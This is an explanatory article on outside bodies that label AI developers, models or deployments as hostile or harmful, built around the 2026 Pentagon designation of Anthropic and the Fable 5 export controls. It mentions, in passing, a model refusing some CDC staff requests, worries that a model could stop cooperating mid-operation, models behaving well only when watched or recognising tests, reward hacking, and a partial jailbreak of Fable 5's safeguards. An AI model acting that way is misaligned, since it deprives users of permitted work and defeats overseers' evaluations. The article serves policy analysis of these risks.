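# Trusted third parties that classify AI systems, actors and deployments as hostile or harmful

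## What a third-party classifier is, and two cases in which one side decided alone

A third-party classifier is a body outside a dispute that decides whether an AI developer, an AI model or a particular use of a model counts as hostile or harmful. It is meant for disputes in which the two sides distrust each other and each has an interest in the label. For example, a government that wants better terms from a company can call the company a security risk, a company with a product to launch can call the product safe, and two rival states can each describe the other's systems as weapons and their own as defences. Onlookers learn little from such labels, because the side that applied them might well have done so whatever the facts were. They would learn more from a finding by someone whom both sides had agreed in advance to believe.

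Other fields have bodies that do similar work. International inspectors determine whether an army has used chemical weapons, United Nations committees keep lists of terrorists, and security companies decide which programs count as malicious software. No such body had that role in two 2026 disputes between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the government applied the label itself.

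A third-party classifier is an institution. In computing, "classifier" also means a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as the safety classifiers that AI companies use to screen users' requests to a model.

A third-party classifier can label an actor, a system or a deployment. The actor is whoever builds or uses the AI, such as a company, an army or a criminal group. The system is the model itself. A deployment is a particular use of the model, together with its safeguards and users. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two deployments of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. A finding about Fable 5 therefore may not hold for Mythos 5.

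"Hostile" and "harmful" also mean different things. An actor or system is hostile if it aims to injure another party, and harmful if it is likely to cause injury above some stated level, whatever anyone intended. A careless developer can be harmful without being hostile, while a hostile actor with a weak model can do almost no damage. Labeling a harmless case "harmful" is a false positive, and failing to label a harmful one is a false negative.

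A few terms recur in both disputes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often define the category by the computing power used to train the model. A safeguard stops a model from giving dangerous help, and a jailbreak is a way around a safeguard, sometimes just an unusual wording of the request. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by trying to get it to write working attack code. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, records and practices against a standard. It might check whether the developer ran the tests it reported.

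### The four tasks in a classification

Classification involves four tasks, which different people can do. The first is to set the criterion, for instance that no public model may give an amateur working code for an attack on a power grid. The second is to find the facts, such as what testers got the model to produce, how much skill they needed and how many hours it took. The third is to apply the label, which means deciding whether those facts meet the criterion. The fourth is to decide how to respond to the label, which can mean withdrawing the model, cancelling a contract, imposing a fine or, sometimes, doing nothing.

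Fact-finding is the easiest of these to hand to an outsider, because it requires access and expertise but no authority over anyone. An outsider can also apply the label. If the criterion is precise, the label nearly follows from the facts, but if it is as vague as "unacceptable risk", the labeller ends up making policy. The criterion itself is harder to hand over. Experts can draft it, but the parties or a legislature have to adopt it as their own, because it involves choosing how much danger to accept for how much benefit. Action mostly stays with whoever controls the contract, the market or the border. An outside body can publish a finding or withhold a certificate, but it then depends on others to respond as they promised.

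The argument for splitting the four tasks is that a party that performs them all can first choose the action it wants and then look for facts to justify it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Relations were good for two years. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for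 a new clause that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a social-media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation in a post of his own and barred military contractors from any commercial activity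 with the company. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), written by lawyers for their clients, points out that neither man cited a legal authority.

Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March. He had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under both section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Within days the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

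The government argued that the president and his commanders answer for military decisions, and that a supplier able to rule out lawful uses holds a veto over those decisions. It also raised doubts about reliability. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that a company with strong objections to the department's work might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company had offered exceptions to its two limits only if officials telephoned for permission in real time. The government also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some of the staff's requests in 2025. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority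 Under FASCSA* (2026) adds the department's stated fear that soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating during active operations.

The third strand explains why the department did not keep Claude for office work. Michael gave the reason in a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He said that the companies in the department's supply chain develop weapons, so a product whose terms exclude weapons development is useless to them and puts the chain at risk.

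Anthropic responded mostly with technical evidence. It showed the court, without rebuttal from the government, that it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. An installed model changes only when a new version replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The two limits existed only in the contract, with no mechanism to enforce them. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation abroad. Anthropic defended the limits by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress had written surveillance law without AI in mind.

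During the litigation, the government's lawyers abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin noted that they also conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future version before delivering it. This concern is serious in principle, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every developer, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the department's own tests would be insufficient. Competent outsiders could have partly settled the question, but nobody asked them to.

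Because two laws were involved, the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Her strongest evidence included an email about the draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. He wrote, "I think we are very close here."

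The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the 2018 law, FASCSA. It refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The outcome depended on the law's wording. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read "manipulate" to include training a model to decline certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but they said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They added that it did not matter whether Anthropic could reach into installed models, because the department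 would need new versions and Anthropic would train them. They also did not require the Secretary to review every possible use of Claude in search of a milder measure.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

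Section 3252 covers hostile suppliers, while FASCSA, as the majority reads it, covers any supplier whose choices might leave the department without a function it needs. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. So one company, on largely the same conduct, is a supply-chain risk under FASCSA but not under Section 3252. The government designated the actor, although the dispute was over the terms of a deployment and the government conceded that the system was ordinary.

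On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, writing that the decision "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels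 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Going into December 2026, the section 3252 designation is void and the FASCSA designation is in force. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude, according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode.

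### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute was shorter and concerned a different danger. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep that ability from the public. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models) and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack those safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had warned that somebody would probably find one eventually.

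Researchers at Amazon then found a partial workaround. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and gave no specific details of the concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

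Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), from the consultancy Digital Applied, identified it as an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a given item. If that is right, it would explain the speed, since such a letter binds its recipient without a general rule.

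The government's letter did not set out its reasons, so its case has to be reconstructed, and it is stronger than the letter made it look. Officials already regarded models of this class as a security matter. Michael had told CNBC in May that the Mythos model was "a separate national security moment". Fable 5 gave the public access to the same underlying model, with safeguards as the main limit on ordinary users' access to its full ability. By the third day after launch, researchers at a large and competent company had bypassed one of those safeguards. An official reading their report could not know whether the weakness was narrow or the first sign of a wider one, and Anthropic had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Because a suspension can be reversed and an attack on a bank or a power grid cannot, it makes sense on that reasoning to stop access first and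 investigate afterwards.

Anthropic replied that the government had misjudged the evidence. It had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws, as defenders do every day. The company later tested other models on the examples in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a finding of this size justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

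The comparison with weaker models is the strongest point on Anthropic's side, because a jailbreak that yields only what is freely available elsewhere adds little danger. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was negotiating to get its product back on sale. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a more determined person might have obtained more by the same method.

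The two sides settled in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Wider access to Mythos 5 was still under discussion then. Bove (2026) confirms the 1 July date in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. News reports of the interruption's length range from two to three weeks. According to Anthropic's posts, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19.

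Each side could claim some gain from the outcome. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker warning of serious jailbreaks. It also trained a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but stops harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Neither side has published enough to judge whether the 18 days prevented any harm.

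### What both disputes lacked

Neither case began with an agreed criterion. For two years the Department of War had not treated Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk. The two laws it then invoked define a supply-chain risk differently, so the same conduct met one definition and not the other. The appeals judges split over how to read the broader one. In the export case, no measure existed. Anthropic observed afterwards that the industry has no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak and that governments have no standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies writing the scale would also be judged by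 it.

Neither dispute began with shared evidence. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), Hegseth dated his FASCSA determination 3 March, but Anthropic did not receive it until 19 March, ten days after going to court. In June, Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the directive.

No neutral party established the facts in either case. Michael assessed the risk posed by a company he was still bargaining with. The Commerce Department had specialists in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account appeared on the day the controls ended. Even if CAISI had published a verdict, it would have come from an office of the department that had issued the order.

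Finally, neither case included an appeal on the substance. The Pentagon case went to court, but judges who review an agency's decision ask whether the law and the record allowed it, and they give the government wide latitude on national security. Neither court tried to determine for itself how dangerous Claude is. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic could no longer complain about the lack of advance notice, because the Secretary had considered its objections afterwards and rejected them on 3 June. The official who imposed the label had therefore also heard the first appeal against it. The export case had only a negotiation, which by Anthropic's account had no rules, protocol or playbook, TechCentral reported in July. By then, the heads of several AI companies were already backing a plan for a standing body to test frontier models. Anthropic had said on the night of the shutdown that the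 government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected to the lack of a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

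## Defining hostile and harmful, and where to set the threshold

A classifier's staff need to know which technical facts count before they can gather them, and the relevant facts differ for "hostile" and "harmful". To establish hostile intent, investigators look for orders, internal messages, choice of targets, concealment and past conduct. Much of that evidence is secret, and some of it is held by intelligence services on one side of the dispute. Testers can often measure likely harm without knowing anyone's motives. One method is the uplift study, which compares people doing a dangerous task alone, people doing it with AI help, and the AI doing it unaided. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 suggested such studies for measuring manipulation.

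Findings of harm and hostility also call for different responses. A developer can usually repair a harmful deployment and ask for a new test. A hostile actor has a strong incentive to fake the repair, so the usual response is to exclude it. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court upheld an exclusion without finding any ill intent, yet "supply-chain risk" sounds to most people like an accusation of sabotage. The third party should therefore state whether its label rests on a finding of harm or hostility.

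Models raise a further problem because people disagree about whether a model can intend anything. The experts in London worried about models that behave well under observation and pursue other aims when unobserved. A classifier can avoid the question of intent by treating this as an effect and measuring how often the model's behaviour changes when the information it has suggests that nobody is watching.

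Dual-use abilities are hard to classify as hostile or harmful because they serve attack and defence equally well. The usual example is finding software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it and an attacker has to find it before exploiting it, so until then both may ask a model for exactly the same thing. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that adversaries would find such weaknesses anyway.

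An American official might accept that argument and still describe the same discovery in a Chinese laboratory as preparation for code-breaking, and a Chinese official might do the reverse. The models' abilities would be identical in both cases. The cases would differ in who held the result, whom they had told and whether anyone was replacing the weak cryptography. No one can learn these facts about actors and deployments by testing the model alone.

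### Definitions in law

US legislators have tried to define harm by its outcomes. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private assessors would examine the largest AI developers. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

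- gives "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This is a definition of harm, since the developer's motives play no part in it. The casualty and damage figures give an assessor specific numbers to apply. However, the bill attaches no probability to "foreseeable and material", so one honest assessor could read those words as one chance in ten and another as one in ten thousand. The single-incident rule might also exclude some large harms. A fraud that took $500 from each of four million people would cost $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that it was four million incidents. The list of crimes still makes intent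 relevant. Killing is murder only if the killer has a guilty state of mind, so an assessor would have to decide what the equivalent is in a model.

The exclusions matter as much as the definition. One covers information publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. That argument would not fit this exclusion, because the weaker models were also foundation models. Anthropic could still argue that help from a model on public sale is "publicly available" and so falls outside the weapons clause. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so in a dispute between a company and the government, the definition would apply only to the company.

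The emergency category has a weaker definition. Emergency orders are based on an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years, so the definition, read literally, covers almost any catastrophic risk. A usable definition would give a period and a probability, for example a one per cent chance of catastrophe within 90 days.

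The bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. (The printed bill misprints this as "10✖26"; the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure.) A compute threshold is attractive because a developer knows the number of operations in advance and an auditor can check it against records. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from less of it.

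On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The very largest may still exceed that figure, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', which makes the recommendation more credible. Under the bill, however, regulators could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it to 10^25.

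The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses a compute threshold, but lets providers contest the result. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that create systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The provider must notify the European Commission, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can raise or lower the threshold as the technology changes. This arrangement copes better with a bad proxy, since officials can exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes and add those it misses, although the Commission judges objections to its own designations.

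The AI Act prohibits particular uses of AI, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that the distortion was intended. But the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems that rival states would most want an outsider to classify.

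### The undefined "destabilizing AI project"

A vague definition can lead one state to attack another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI development by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The trigger is a "destabilizing AI project", roughly one that could upset the balance of power, but the paper does not define the term precisely.

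The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of advanced AI, examined the proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay starts from deterrence theory, in which a red line works only if nobody can take the unwanted step without crossing it, the other side can detect a crossing, and both sides know where the line is. Hendrycks later gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of such a line. He thought this would take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt the research.

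MIRI answered that the process might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a line so close to the danger leaves no margin for error. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Intentions are also hard to judge, because a model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, whatever its makers intended. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

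These objections are convincing against the definition, but the first may overstate the case against the strategy as a whole, since a rival that is unsure where the line is may also stay further from it. MIRI preferred to draw the line earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. McCandlish's figures weaken the case for that alternative, because if developers can build frontier models with less computing power, smaller and less visible facilities become dangerous. The LessWrong user backslashN drew this conclusion about international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

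### The dispute over perplexity

If computing power is a poor stand-in, a classifier could measure something closer to what the model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure of this kind on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models learn first by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

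L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(actual next token)

and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76 the figure is about 2.1.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He argues for using loss because tests for known dangers cannot detect abilities that nobody thought to test for, while a falling loss is a sign that new abilities are likely. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stop at each one until they can monitor models better.

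Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and OpenAI did not say who would enforce a limit.

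Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for sharing the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. His objections concern its use as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used, in which the capability score comes from Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

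| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan next objected that developers could easily game the measure. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, they could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice. This is easier than cheating on most benchmarks, which requires making a model look better than it is. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase rewards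 in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that such flaws contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that perplexity misses chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, and that developers use different test data. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models improved a great deal. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research, and would bring in resident outside auditors.

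For a third-party classifier, the gaming objection matters most. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI took its figures from private code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic calculated the capability scores in Kaplan's reply. An outside body could make scores easier to compare by running every company's model on its own secret test text and dividing the result by the number of characters instead of tokens. It would still need training records to catch a developer that had deliberately raised its model's loss. Perplexity is therefore useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but too weak to determine the conclusions of that examination.

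### How the costs of error set the threshold

Even a perfect measure leaves open how much evidence is enough. Suppose the classifier has studied a deployment and puts the probability that it is harmful at p. Labelling it harmful is a mistake if it is harmless, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Labelling it harmless is a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN, the cost of a false negative. The harmful label has the lower expected cost when

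(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging gives the rule: label the case harmful when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed danger. If a security agency loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a missed danger, its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If a developer loses 4 from a false alarm, because it has to withdraw a product, and only 1 from a missed danger, because most of the damage falls on other people, its threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

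If the agency and the developer receive the same report, which puts the probability of harm at 0.3, the agency's expected loss is 0.7 for the harmful label and 2.7 for the harmless label. The developer's is 2.8 for the harmful label and 0.3 for the harmless label. The agency therefore chooses the harmful label and the developer chooses the harmless one, although neither has misread the evidence. They will disagree about every case where the probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.8, and better testing will help only when it moves the probability out of that range.

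An outside classifier therefore needs an agreed threshold as well as agreed facts. The two sides could get one by adding together their losses from each kind of error. In this example, the total loss is 5 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed danger, so the joint threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33. But each side then gains by exaggerating its losses. If the agency doubled both of its stated losses, the threshold would fall to 6/25, or 0.24. It is safer to fix the threshold before anyone knows which cases will come up.

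Many definitions contain a threshold without stating it. Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. The Act doesn't specify these values, so whoever assigns them decides the result. Requiring proof before any action amounts to setting a threshold close to 1. Several participants at the London meeting objected to the AI industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" because they feared that such a high threshold would mean regulators never addressed harms that are slow and hard to measure.

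### Rare harms and false alarms

A good test can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 deployments are harmful, and a test flags 95% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It would flag 95 harmful deployments and 495 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
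| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged deployments, or about 16%, are harmful. Harmless deployments are so common that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more false positives than true ones. Improving specificity, the share of harmless deployments correctly left unflagged, helps most. The harmful share of flagged deployments rises to 49% at 99% specificity and to 91% at 99.9%.

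At a probability of 0.16, the agency in the earlier example would ban every flagged deployment and the developer would ban none, but they might agree on a milder step. Suppose a short hold would prevent the same harm while a second team investigates, and an unnecessary hold costs the developer 0.1, compared with 4 for an unnecessary ban. The developer's threshold for a hold is then 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so both sides would support a hold for every flagged case. This is the main argument for graded labels. With a single label and a single severe consequence, the two sides disagree whenever the probability falls between their thresholds. With graded labels, "needs review" can lead to a hold or closer monitoring at a low probability, and "harmful" can lead to a ban at a high one.

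If the second team applies a different test of the same accuracy, about 90 of the 95 harmful deployments fail again, along with about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. A deployment that fails both tests has about a 78% chance of being harmful, just short of the developer's threshold of 80%. Failing a third such test would raise that to almost 99%. But each round also misses some harmful deployments. After two rounds, the process has missed about 10 of the original 100, up from 5 after the first.

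All this depends on the tests making different mistakes. If the second team reruns the first team's prompts, it will probably repeat the first team's errors, and in the worst case the figure stays at 16%. A reviewer therefore needs separate methods and preferably separate staff.

The arithmetic suits deployments and users because there are enough of them to estimate a base rate. Developers release only a few dozen frontier models a year, and nobody knows what fraction of them is harmful or how often the tests miss a dangerous one. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would lower the tests' sensitivity by an unknown amount. For a new frontier model, p is an expert's judgment, and a classifier should publish it as a range with its reasons. If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.5, the classifier should label the model "needs review", because the range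 includes values on both sides of the joint threshold of 0.33.

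## When both sides would accept an outside classifier

Definitions and thresholds are of little use unless both sides accept the rulings of the body that applies them. A side has reason to accept an outside classifier if it expects to lose less with one than without one. Its losses can come from a rival's dangerous system, a false label on its own system, or the retaliation that follows either.

Suppose that without a classifier A expects to lose 10 and B expects to lose 6. A neutral classifier would prevent many of the false accusations and missed dangers, and would leave each side with a loss of 4. Let t be the classifier's tilt towards A, meaning the amount by which its decisions favour A compared with those of a neutral body. A then loses 4 − t and B loses 4 + t, so

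- A accepts if 4 − t ≤ 10, which means t ≥ −6;
- B accepts if 4 + t ≤ 6, which means t ≤ 2.

Both sides accept any classifier with −6 ≤ t ≤ 2, which includes a neutral body and some that favour one side. A would accept a heavy tilt against itself because its alternative is so bad.

Now suppose B grows stronger, perhaps because its models overtake A's, and would lose only 3 without a classifier. B then accepts only if 4 + t ≤ 3, or t ≤ −1. If A would still lose 10 without a classifier, the acceptable range runs from −6 to −1. This range excludes zero, so B will reject a neutral body, though both sides would accept one that favours B within that range. A body that both sides accept may therefore still be tilted.

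A deal remains possible because the two sides together would lose 13 without a classifier and 8 with one. They can share that gain without changing the classifications. If A gives B some other benefit worth s, A loses 4 + s and B loses 4 − s under a neutral body, and both accept when s is between 1 and 6. A might pay B's inspection costs or share safety research. This is better than a tilt, which would secure B's consent through wrong labels. But if A cannot offer such a benefit, B will probably seek an advantage through the definitions and appointments.

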